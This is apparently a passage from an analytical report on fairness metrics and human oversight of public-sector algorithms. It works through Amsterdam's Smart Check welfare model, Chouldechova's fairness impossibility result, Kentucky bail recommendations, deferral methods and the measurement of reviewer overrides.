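The false positive share is the number of applicants wrongly flagged divided by the whole group, and the false positive rate is the same number divided by those with nothing wrong. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion of the group with nothing wrong. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53.0%, which leaves a base rate of 47.0%. Of all Dutch applicants, the model flagged 13.70% wrongly and 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% rightly. Its detection rate, the share of applications with a problem that it flags, is therefore 20.88 / 47.0, or 44.4%.

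Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the published measures. The model flagged them more often, wrongly flagged a larger share of the whole group, and was much more likely to flag those who had done nothing wrong. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The detection rate was lower for Dutch applicants, which benefited them if being missed meant avoiding the consequences, but harmed them if it led to a debt that the city later collected, as the city feared.

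City officials chose to equalise the false positive share. They reasoned that a needless investigation is harmful and that every group should bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and captured little of its overall impact on vulnerable groups.

The measure they chose, the false positive share, is the percentage of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. A group with a higher base rate has a smaller proportion of people with nothing wrong, so if the shares are equal, each of those people is more likely to be flagged. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 15%, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing wrong and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. The difference almost disappears when base rates are low. At base rates of 3% and 5%, for example, the same 15% share gives false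 positive rates of 15.5% and 15.8%.

The choice also affects how the city should judge the staff who check flags. Suppose an employee looks especially hard for reasons to clear non-Dutch applicants, and mostly clears people who have done nothing wrong. This narrows the gap in the false positive share, but it also makes the remaining non-Dutch flags more reliable, which widens the gap in the false discovery rate.

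### Where the base rates came from

Base rates of 47% and 60% cannot describe Amsterdam's applicants in general, since caseworkers were flagging only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports had results for the training and test cases, a trial on recent applications, and the later pilot, but it does not say which of these produced the published figures. The training and test cases seem the most likely source, because more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy". However, the non-Dutch false positive share is 1.29 times the Dutch one, which is close to the 30% gap Lighthouse Reports gives for the trial.

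The base rates may come from investigations that caseworkers chose to start, in which case bias could have affected them. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so staff may have been more willing to label a non-Dutch person's application as worth investigating, which would inflate the non-Dutch base rate.

The way cases are selected for investigation could have the same effect even if every label were right. Suppose caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on fairly weak grounds, but non-Dutch applicants only on strong ones. Investigators would then find problems in a larger share of the non-Dutch cases, and a model trained on those cases would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it would fit the city's finding that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, whereas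 the original model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people and men.

### What cannot be equal at the same time

A dispute over an American court tool led to the best-known result on these conflicts. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The company that sold it replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that equal reliability made some difference in error rates unavoidable because 51% of Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

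Her proof rests on one equation. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *v* for precision (the share of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate) and *d* for the detection rate. Then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *d*

The equation follows from counting people. A share *p* × *d* of the group is correctly flagged. There are (1 − *v*) / *v* wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying *p* × *d* by this ratio gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share of people with nothing wrong, gives the false positive rate.

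For Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, the three terms are 0.888, 0.656 and 0.444, which multiply to 25.8%. For non-Dutch applicants, they are 1.482, 0.500 and 0.592, which multiply to 43.9%. Both products match the published rates to within rounding. This is a weak test because the base rates came from the same figures, but it shows that the published numbers are consistent with one another.

If the city had made flags equally reliable for both groups, with a false discovery rate of one third, and had found half the problem applications in each, only the first term would differ between the groups. The false positive rate would then be 22% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had instead equalised the false positive rate at 30% and the detection rate at 50%, 40% of Dutch flags would be wrong, compared with 29% of non-Dutch flags. While the base rates differ, no adjustment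 can equalise all three rates unless the model makes no false positives or finds no problem applications.

Chouldechova also showed that when a flag brings a penalty, the difference in average penalty between people in two groups who have done nothing wrong is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If an investigation delayed a first payment by 14 days (an invented figure), Amsterdam's gap of 18 percentage points would mean that non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong waited an average of two and a half days longer than their Dutch counterparts. This is a good reason to monitor the false positive rate whenever being flagged harms people.

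### Correcting the model by reweighting

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The analysts responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among the other applications.

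Suppose the data held 100 people from each group, and that 50 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applications were investigation-worthy. Weights of 1.1 and 0.92 on the investigation-worthy cases, and 0.9 and 1.125 on the others, bring both groups to 55%. The model then has no reason to treat a fact as a warning sign merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants. (These numbers are invented, and the city may have used a different formula.)

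Reweighting a model means assuming that the difference in base rates comes from biased records. If that is correct, the model becomes fairer and may also become more accurate, but if the difference is real, reweighting keeps the model from reflecting it.

The approach seemed to work at first. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The analysts did not try to correct the bias against men.

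### Whether closing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports concludes from this that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in the false discovery rate, the share flagged, or both, and calls this mathematically guaranteed. This is a stronger claim than Chouldechova proved. Her result means that the gaps cannot all be zero, but it does not rule out reducing all of them.

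A small change to the Amsterdam figures gives a counterexample. Suppose the city found new information, such as a more reliable record of income, that made problems easier to spot in Dutch applications and made no difference to the others. The base rates stay at 47.0% and 59.7%.

| Measure | Dutch, original | Dutch, new information | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 40.0% | 53.0% |
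| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 14.4% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 27.2% | 43.9% |
| Detection rate | 44.4% | 54.4% | 59.2% |

Every gap in the table narrows, and the model detects more of the cases it is meant to flag. However, the city becomes slightly more likely to investigate a Dutch applicant needlessly.

The trade-off that Lighthouse Reports observed was still real. The analysts had no new information and were moving flags from non-Dutch to Dutch people, whose flags were already less reliable. Adding weaker Dutch cases and dropping the weakest non-Dutch ones could be expected to push the two false discovery rates further apart. A public body that only adjusts weights or thresholds should expect this kind of conflict, but it may be able to reduce it by gathering better information about the group its model predicts badly.

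### Why the pilot flagged too many people

The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's accounts it started in April. The model was supposed to lead to fewer investigations, with a higher chance that each would find a problem. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations, and the chance of finding a problem barely changed.

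The most likely cause is the threshold. The analysts trained the model on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, then used it on applicants in general. In data where half the cases have a problem, a score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of applicants have a problem, the same score means odds of roughly 0.1 to 1, or a chance of about 9%. By the threshold rule, a city that flags at that level treats one missed case as being as bad as about ten needless investigations. If the score were the actual probability of a problem, a threshold of 0.56 would imply that a missed case is slightly less bad than a needless investigation.

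The calculation is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share with problems is unknown. It also assumes that people under suspicion and ordinary applicants differ only in the share who have a problem. But it shows roughly how large the mistake was. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to keep the meaning that 0.56 had in the training data.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold. That would have reduced the number of investigations. But error rates depend on the threshold, and a model that looks fair at 0.56 may not be fair at 0.94, so the city would have had to repeat its fairness tests at the new threshold.

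The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and the number of false positives fell. It gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports used totals supplied by the city, so the journalists' account is more convincing. Their data were still imperfect, because the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists also report that the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, its results could only be compared with caseworkers' results from an earlier period. However, the Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model.

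### Why the bias changed direction

The other failure in the pilot was that the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first test. A badly placed threshold does not explain this failure.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. The analysts set the weights to cancel a difference between groups in the old investigations. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same correction would bias the model against people with Dutch nationality. Overcorrection cannot easily explain the change between men and women, since the analysts had not reweighted by gender. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or the staff who checked the flags may have judged some groups more strictly. The pilot's bias was in the same direction as the caseworkers'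 own.

Chance could also explain the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a gap of 22% would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A difference that large would occur by chance in nearly one pilot in five. If the model wrongly flagged 25%, the gap would mean 220 women and 180 men, a difference much less likely to arise by chance. According to the city, the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot's manager said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about another year of testing. An inconclusive test is a poor basis for calling the model biased, but it also doesn't show that the model was fair, which the city had required before going ahead.

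### When fairness costs little accuracy

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that, in four settings, a fairer model did not have to be a worse one, although Amsterdam's experience can suggest that it does. They built models to choose 500 people in a Kansas county for mental health outreach, to pick apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, to find 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and to identify 1,000 school fundraising requests likely to fail.

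Without correction, all the models had much higher detection rates for some groups than for others. In Kansas the rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers then gave each group its own threshold, set to equalise detection rates while keeping the total number of places the same. They chose the thresholds on earlier data and tested them on later data. Disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

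A plausible reason is that equalising detection rates mostly swaps people near the cut-off, whose scores are similar. If an outreach programme with 500 places replaces 50 people who each have a 40% chance of needing help with 50 who have a 35% chance, it reaches two or three fewer people who need help, and its precision falls by half a percentage point.

This finding is compatible with Chouldechova's result that several measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once when base rates differ between groups, whatever the model is for. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised one measure and examined how this affected overall accuracy. Their method lets precision differ between groups, so someone who cared about equal precision could still call the result unfair.

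Their result also comes from programmes that offer help or protection, with a fixed number of places and a target that staff could observe later. They argue that such programmes should give most weight to the people they fail to reach, and that punitive programmes should give more weight to false positives. Smart Check, by contrast, sent people to investigators, had no fixed number of places, and was trained on labels that the city itself considered subjective. Even so, its reweighting did not seem to reduce accuracy in the city's internal tests. Problems appeared when the city used the model on live applicants. Separate thresholds would also have been awkward for Amsterdam, because staff would have had to look up each applicant's nationality and hold Dutch and foreign applicants to different standards.

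### Who chose and who objected

Before the pilot, the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for the city to stop. It argued that using year of birth to predict wrongdoing was discriminatory, that the city was processing people's data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that all this was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month when officials planned to start it.

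Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that reweighting could make the model fair. He pointed out that a model that treats migrants and women fairly on average can still treat migrant women unfairly, and that the number of such combinations has no obvious limit. In November 2023 he recommended that the city abandon Smart Check, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk.

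The critics questioned whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, not whether it should equalise the false positive share or the false positive rate, so no choice of measure could have satisfied them. Officials also cannot safely guess what claimants would accept. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to make benefit decisions faster but with more wrongful refusals. People on benefits were less willing than others to accept this trade-off. Those not on benefits overestimated how far recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

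Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council backed him in April 2024. He said later that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

When the city stopped Smart Check, caseworkers went back to doing the first screening. In the city's own analysis, they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back was also a decision, and that the old process had its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

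## Deciding what the official sees and may change

Unlike Amsterdam, a public body that keeps both a model and an official has to decide whether the official sees the score before she forms a view, which cases she reviews, and how much effort it takes to disagree with the model. These choices affect how often she overrides the model and whether the file will later contain her reasons.

### Judging before or after seeing the score

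An office can show the official the score as soon as she opens a claim, or ask her to record a provisional decision first. Showing the score first risks anchoring, in which people start from a figure they have seen and move too little away from it. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which participants who saw a model's prediction anchored on it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory work that found anchoring under time pressure. Both findings come from experiments outside public offices, so they show that the danger exists but not how large it is for a trained official.

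The order also affects what a manager can learn from the file. If the official records her view before and after seeing the score, her manager can count how often the score changed her mind and in which direction. If she sees the score first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she reached the same conclusion independently or copied it.

Asking the official to judge each claim before she sees the score takes longer, because she has to read the whole file without the score's help. It also achieves little if she receives only flagged claims, since she already knows that the model flagged them. To get an independent judgement, the office would have to mix in some unflagged claims without telling her which were which. It would take less time to ask for a provisional decision before showing the score in only a random sample of cases. This would measure how far the score anchors her decisions,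 but would not prevent anchoring in the other cases.

### A score or a recommendation

An official who sees only a score of 0.3 must decide what action it warrants. With a recommendation, someone has already applied a threshold to the score to suggest an action. Public bodies often introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed officials' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

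Kentucky judges set bail by telephone, usually in a few minutes. A court officer interviewed the defendant, filled in a points checklist and could tell the judge whether the risk of rearrest or of missing court was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The checklist and its risk levels stayed the same, so judges received new advice based on the same predictions. If judges had used the checklist only as information about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions.

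| Cases | Releases without money bail before the law | Increase due to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | up to 15 points |
| Close to the high-risk cut-off | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Minor charges with no risk factors | 66% | about 15 points |

The middle row gives the most careful estimate. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and those with 14 as high risk, so two very similar people received different treatment. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because defendants above the line more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points.

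The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who had not considered it before. To account for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Crossing that boundary changed leniency by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the effect near the high-risk cut-off is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase over the starting rate of 16%.

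Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge. The public notices when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can observe that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge demands money. A judge who thinks only of the consequences for herself will demand money if the blame for a bad release is more than 2.5 times as bad for her as detaining him. If it is three times as bad, she demands money, but if the recommendation shifts a third of the blame to the legislature, it is only twice as bad and she releases him.

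The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it showed them what legislators wanted, or because following it meant they did not have to give a reason. The results are strong evidence against the idea that recommendations work only by conveying information. The recommendation made release without money bail more likely even when the charge was minor and the defendant had no record, and judges hardly need a checklist to know that the risk is low in those cases.

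Recommendations can affect decisions even when they are wrong. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence affected the sentence judges imposed. She also cites Hausman's research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their system. This evidence is weaker because the authorities changed the predictions at the same time.

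Kentucky's legislators used the recommendation to change the trade-off as well as to improve predictions. About 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. A judge who demanded money from a defendant with 10 points may therefore have agreed with the prediction but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept.

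Judges still went against the recommendation in roughly half the cases where it applied. According to Lee and colleagues, Albright found in an earlier version of this research that they did so more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A recommendation makes such departures easy to count. When an official sees only a score, there is no advice to depart from, so the records contain no overrides. Kentucky's records did not, however, show what the court officer and the judge had discussed in any particular case.

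### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Reviewing only flagged cases leaves the existing false negatives in place and can add new ones. Suppose the benefits office's model recommends stopping payment on the 800 claims it flags, of which 480 are correct and 320 are wrong. If officials clear 80% of the correct claims but also mistakenly clear 10% of the wrong ones, they add 32 false negatives.

| | Without review | With review |
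|---|---|---|
| Correct claims stopped | 480 | 96 |
| Wrong claims still paid | 380 | 412 |

The review spares 384 claimants but lets another 32 wrong claims through. It is worthwhile unless missing one wrong claim is at least as bad as wrongly stopping 12 payments. Most people would accept that exchange in a welfare office, but a child protection agency might not, because a missed case can mean a seriously injured child. One-sided review always shifts errors in the same direction, much as a stricter threshold would, so even skilled reviewers cannot use it to reduce the number of missed cases.

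Officials can find missed cases only if the office lets them open files that the model did not flag, and they may have good reason to open them. In a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, cited by Lee and colleagues, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using context that the algorithm did not have. Advisers who can act only on alerts cannot use such context to help students who trigger none.

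The office can also send its officials a random sample of unflagged claims. Of the 9,200 unflagged claims, 380 are wrong, or about 4%, so a sample of 200 would turn up about eight. This is a very inefficient way to find errors, with 24 needless reviews for each wrong claim, but it lets the office estimate how many it misses. If officials found eight wrong claims in the sample, the office could conclude that it is probably missing between about 190 and 710 in total. That range is wide, but reviewing only flagged claims would give the office no estimate.

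### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Judges in Kentucky could override the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk", to the court officer. Other public bodies require written reasons or a supervisor's approval for an override, but let the official agree with a click. If a written reason takes five minutes and an official handles 40 recommendations a day, disagreeing with a quarter of them adds 50 minutes of work a day.

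Critics make this complaint about a British immigration tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office told the ICO, the country's information regulator, that the tool is part of a programme of business rules that include or exclude certain conditions to recommend what immigration action staff should consider next. In August 2025 a campaign group took its objections to the ICO, as Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes. Computer Weekly reports the group's claim that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept the tool's recommendations with little scrutiny.

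Reports that officials must write reasons only when they reject IPIC's advice are harder to confirm. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. This could happen because the tool requires reasons only for rejections, or because reasons are always optional and busy staff leave the box empty. The lawyers represent people affected by the tool, and Privacy International is campaigning against it, so we have only one side's account. That account is better evidence of gaps in the records than of how the Home Office designed the form.

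Asking officials to explain an override is sensible because it discourages them from acting on a hunch and gives the person affected something to challenge. The same arguments apply when an official agrees with a recommendation. If only overrides need reasons, an auditor has no explanation to examine when an official follows a wrong recommendation. An office that cannot require written reasons in every case could require them for a random sample of agreements.

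Officials sometimes disagree with a recommendation even when doing so takes extra effort. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on an American child-welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. A small burden probably matters most in routine work, where officials handle many cases and have little personally at stake in each.

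### How much discretion to allow

A public body may let officials override the model freely, limit the grounds for overriding it, or limit how often they do so. A fixed number of overrides is easy to enforce, but it can be badly matched to the number of claims the model wrongly flags. The benefits office's model wrongly flags 480 claims. If the office allowed only 100 overrides, at least 380 correct claims would stay stopped, however good its officials were. A cap therefore has to take account of the model's false discovery rate.

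Pokharel and colleagues, whose model of a homelessness caseworker with limited overrides appeared earlier, prove that she should override just as often if every household's gain from housing doubled. An override today would be worth twice as much, but so would one saved for later. Her best rate depends on how unequal the gains are. If a few households would gain enormously, she should save her overrides for them. If most would gain by similar amounts, she should use them sooner, because waiting is unlikely to turn up a much better case.

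By their formulas, a caseworker with one override and two periods left should use the override in the first period about 35% of the time if households' gains are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the gains follow a distribution with a long tail of very large values (a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5), the figure is about 17%. It can never exceed 50%, because half the time the default rule already picks the household that would gain more.

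A manager therefore cannot conclude from a low override rate that little is at stake, since the caseworker may be saving her overrides for emergencies. Rationing overrides also leads her to treat identical households differently. Early on, she should override only for a fairly large gain, but in the last period she should use a remaining override for any gain. A household passed over in April might have been housed if its case had come up the following March. This may be efficient, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to treat like cases alike.

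The model assumes that the caseworker can see exactly how much each household would gain. Real caseworkers make mistakes, and a cap on overrides might help by making them give up their weakest ones first. It would also make the records harder to interpret, because a decision that follows the rule could mean that the caseworker agreed with it or that she was saving an override for another case. The office could avoid this by letting her record a disagreement without using an override.

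Tighter control may also hide discretion, as it did in the hospitals that Lipsky described. Lee and colleagues cite ethnographic research by Brayne and Christin in a large police department and a criminal court. It found that algorithmic tools tended to shift discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. An honest record of many overrides may be more useful to a public body than a record that shows few overrides because officials chose some inputs to get the result they wanted.

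### Sending the hard cases to people

In the arrangements described so far, an official looks at every case in which the model recommends action. Under learning to defer, the model decides some cases alone and passes the rest to an official. The public body chooses the coverage, the share of cases the model decides. At 90% coverage, officials receive one case in ten.

The simplest way to choose that one case is selective prediction, which passes on the cases in which the model is least confident. Another method also estimates how likely the official is to make a mistake, so that a case goes to her only if she would probably do better than the model. More advanced methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases that people find difficult.

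Confidence is a poor guide to which cases officials should review when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the benefits office, selective prediction would refer claims with scores near 0.5 to officials. But if the office counts one missed claim as equal to 5.7 needless investigations, the threshold rule sets the cut-off at about 0.15, so a claim that scores 0.5 is well above it and easy to decide. If officials are equally good at judging all claims, they should receive those that score near 0.15, where the decision is close.

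Pesenti and colleagues warn that deferral can also give officials a very lopsided set of cases. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up only 3.2% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the methods passed on between 38% and 48% of the rarer cases. A public body may want this, since the rare cases are often the important ones. But most deferral methods assume that people are equally accurate whatever mix of cases they receive, which the researchers doubted.

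In one experiment, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some received equal numbers of each kind, and others received a set in which 90% were of one kind. Participants were worse at recognising whichever kind was more common. They identified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when most images were smooth, 72% when the set was balanced and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare.

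After a long run of "smooth" answers, participants in the lopsided groups were more likely to switch wrongly to "non-smooth". Pesenti and colleagues, who call this analysis exploratory, suspect that people expected a more even mix. The result also conflicts with older research on airport screening and mammograms, in which people tended to miss whatever was rare. An official who receives mostly correct claims might start to see errors that are not there, or she might stop looking. Telling her what mix to expect could help with the first problem, but the study did not test this, and its participants were not experts making decisions about people.

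Small technical choices can also determine how many cases reach an official. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 policy topics. The configurations differed, for example, in whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy against human coders was almost the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then flagged for review any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across configurations, which would mean between 90 and 4,100 reviews in an office with 10,000 documents.

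| Configuration | Flagged for review | Answers that differ from human coding | Of these, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | about 365 | about a third |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | about 378 | nearly all |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures. The reasoning configuration probably exaggerates the problem. Yorke took the confidence score from one point in the model's output, and when the model wrote out its reasoning first, that point could come before the final answer. An engineer who checked the score would probably notice this. But an office that checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong, and its reviewers would have had almost nothing to review.

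An office could instead send human reviewers the cases on which several configurations disagree. In Yorke's test, this would have sent them 291 questions. It would have missed another 191 on which all eight configurations agreed with each other but not with the human coders. The coders may have been wrong on some of those, but agreement between versions of one model is weak evidence that their answer is right. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so the test does not show what they would do with the cases they received.

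### Whether officials pass on arbitrary differences

Two equally accurate models can give the same person quite different scores because of choices unrelated to that person. Human review is supposed to keep some of these differences from affecting decisions. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does in a field experiment at a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions round.

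The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Each model placed each applicant in one of ten bands. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73% of applicants in different bands, on average about two bands apart. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. This let them vary the score without showing officers one they knew to be worse.

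Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown to officers with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower score. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. If officers were relying on the score, the difference should have grown steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, but it did not.

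The experiment rules out a large influence, which is reassuring, but it does not rule out one that a rejected applicant might care about. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points. Because so few applicants get in, an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, which is not far below the effect that Albright found in Kentucky.

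The experiment also does not show that officers were correcting the models. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether officers allowed for small differences between scores or paid the scores little attention. Admission rates rose with the score, but they would have done so even if nobody had looked at it, because the models were built to predict the university's own decisions. If officers mostly ignored the score, they passed on few of its errors but also gained little from its accurate predictions.

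The university's design may explain some of the difference from Kentucky. Officers saw a band from one to ten, not advice to admit or reject, and the university used no cut-off. They also had essays and recommendation letters to read, while Kentucky judges had a few minutes on the telephone. The officers' professional norms also encouraged them to use their judgement. Lee and colleagues varied none of these features, so they could not tell which mattered.

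### Explanations, training and time

An explanation of the score can help officials catch errors that are visible in a single case, such as a payslip counted twice, but it is much less useful against a mistake that affects every case. Amsterdam's staff could see what had raised each score, but no explanation of one application would have revealed that the threshold was in the wrong place. A fluent explanation also doesn't mean that the answer is better. In Yorke's test, asking the model to reason step by step left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.5% versus 69.6% by default.

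The evidence suggests that practice alone does little to improve accuracy. Participants in the galaxy experiment saw twelve examples and did four practice trials, but nobody told them whether their answers were right, and their accuracy did not improve over 150 images. Many officials similarly lack feedback, since one who wrongly clears a claim may never find out. Regular feedback from rechecked cases might help more than another training day, although the experiment did not compare the two. Experience also seems to matter, since HMRC thought its payroll check too difficult for temporary staff.

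Reviewers may also fail to correct an algorithm's worst recommendations. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Telling officials to watch for errors is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The threshold affects how long officials can spend on each case, because the same staff must review every flagged claim. If the benefits office has 1,600 hours for reviews, its officials can spend two hours on each of 800 claims. If the manager loosens the threshold so that the model flags 2,000, they have 48 minutes for each. The earlier comparison, in which officials found 500 wrong claims with the looser threshold and 320 with the strict one, assumed that every review reaches the right answer. If hurried officials recognise fewer than 64% of the wrong claims they review, they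 will find fewer with the looser threshold than with the strict one, despite doing two and a half times as many reviews.

Learning to defer makes the calculation harder still. When the model takes the easy cases, an official who used to handle a mix gets only difficult ones, and her average time per case rises. A manager who cuts staff in proportion to the number of cases the model handles will therefore leave too few people for the remaining work.

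## Measuring whether reviewers correct or defer

The override rate alone doesn't show whether officials correct the model or defer to it, though a manager will probably look at it first because it is easy to count. Officials may rarely override the model because they defer to it, or because it is usually right and they agree with it. If they override it often, they may be catching many of its mistakes or making many of their own.

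### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams in the benefits office each handle 800 flags like those in the earlier example, 480 on correct claims and 320 on wrong ones. An official either sends the claim for a full investigation, as the model recommends, or overrides the flag and clears the claim. Each team overrides 200 flags, a rate of 25%. Team A decides which flags to override by reading the files closely, while Team B chooses at random.

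| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims cleared | 170 | 120 |
| Wrong claims cleared | 30 | 80 |
| Net gain if *R* = 5 | 20 | −280 |
| Net gain if *R* = 1 | 140 | 40 |

A team's net gain over an office that follows every flag is the number of correct claims it clears minus *R* times the number of wrong claims it clears, where *R* is the number of needless investigations that are as bad as one missed wrong claim. If *R* is 5, Team A's net gain is 170 − 150 = 20 and Team B's is −280. If *R* is 1, both are positive.

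Team A does better than Team B at any cost ratio. But Team B is judged harmful when *R* is above 1.5 and helpful when it is below, although its officials choose at random in both cases. With *R* = 1, an office should flag only claims that are more likely than not to be wrong, but only 40% of the 800 flagged claims are wrong. The office is investigating too many people, so clearing any of them at random is an improvement. Clearing all 800 would gain 160 units, more than Team A gains by reading the files.

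The office therefore has to state its cost ratio, *R*, before anyone can judge whether review is working. It should do so before seeing the results, because a manager who sets *R* afterwards can choose the verdict on Team B.

### Corrective and harmful override rates

Two rates distinguish the teams better than the override rate does. The corrective override rate is the share of wrong recommendations that officials override, which is 170 / 480, or 35%, for Team A and 25% for Team B. The harmful override rate is the share of right recommendations that officials override, which is 30 / 320, or 9%, for Team A and 25% for Team B. If officials override at random, the two rates will be equal, apart from chance variation. The gap between the rates, 26 percentage points for Team A and zero for Team B, measures how well each team's officials tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

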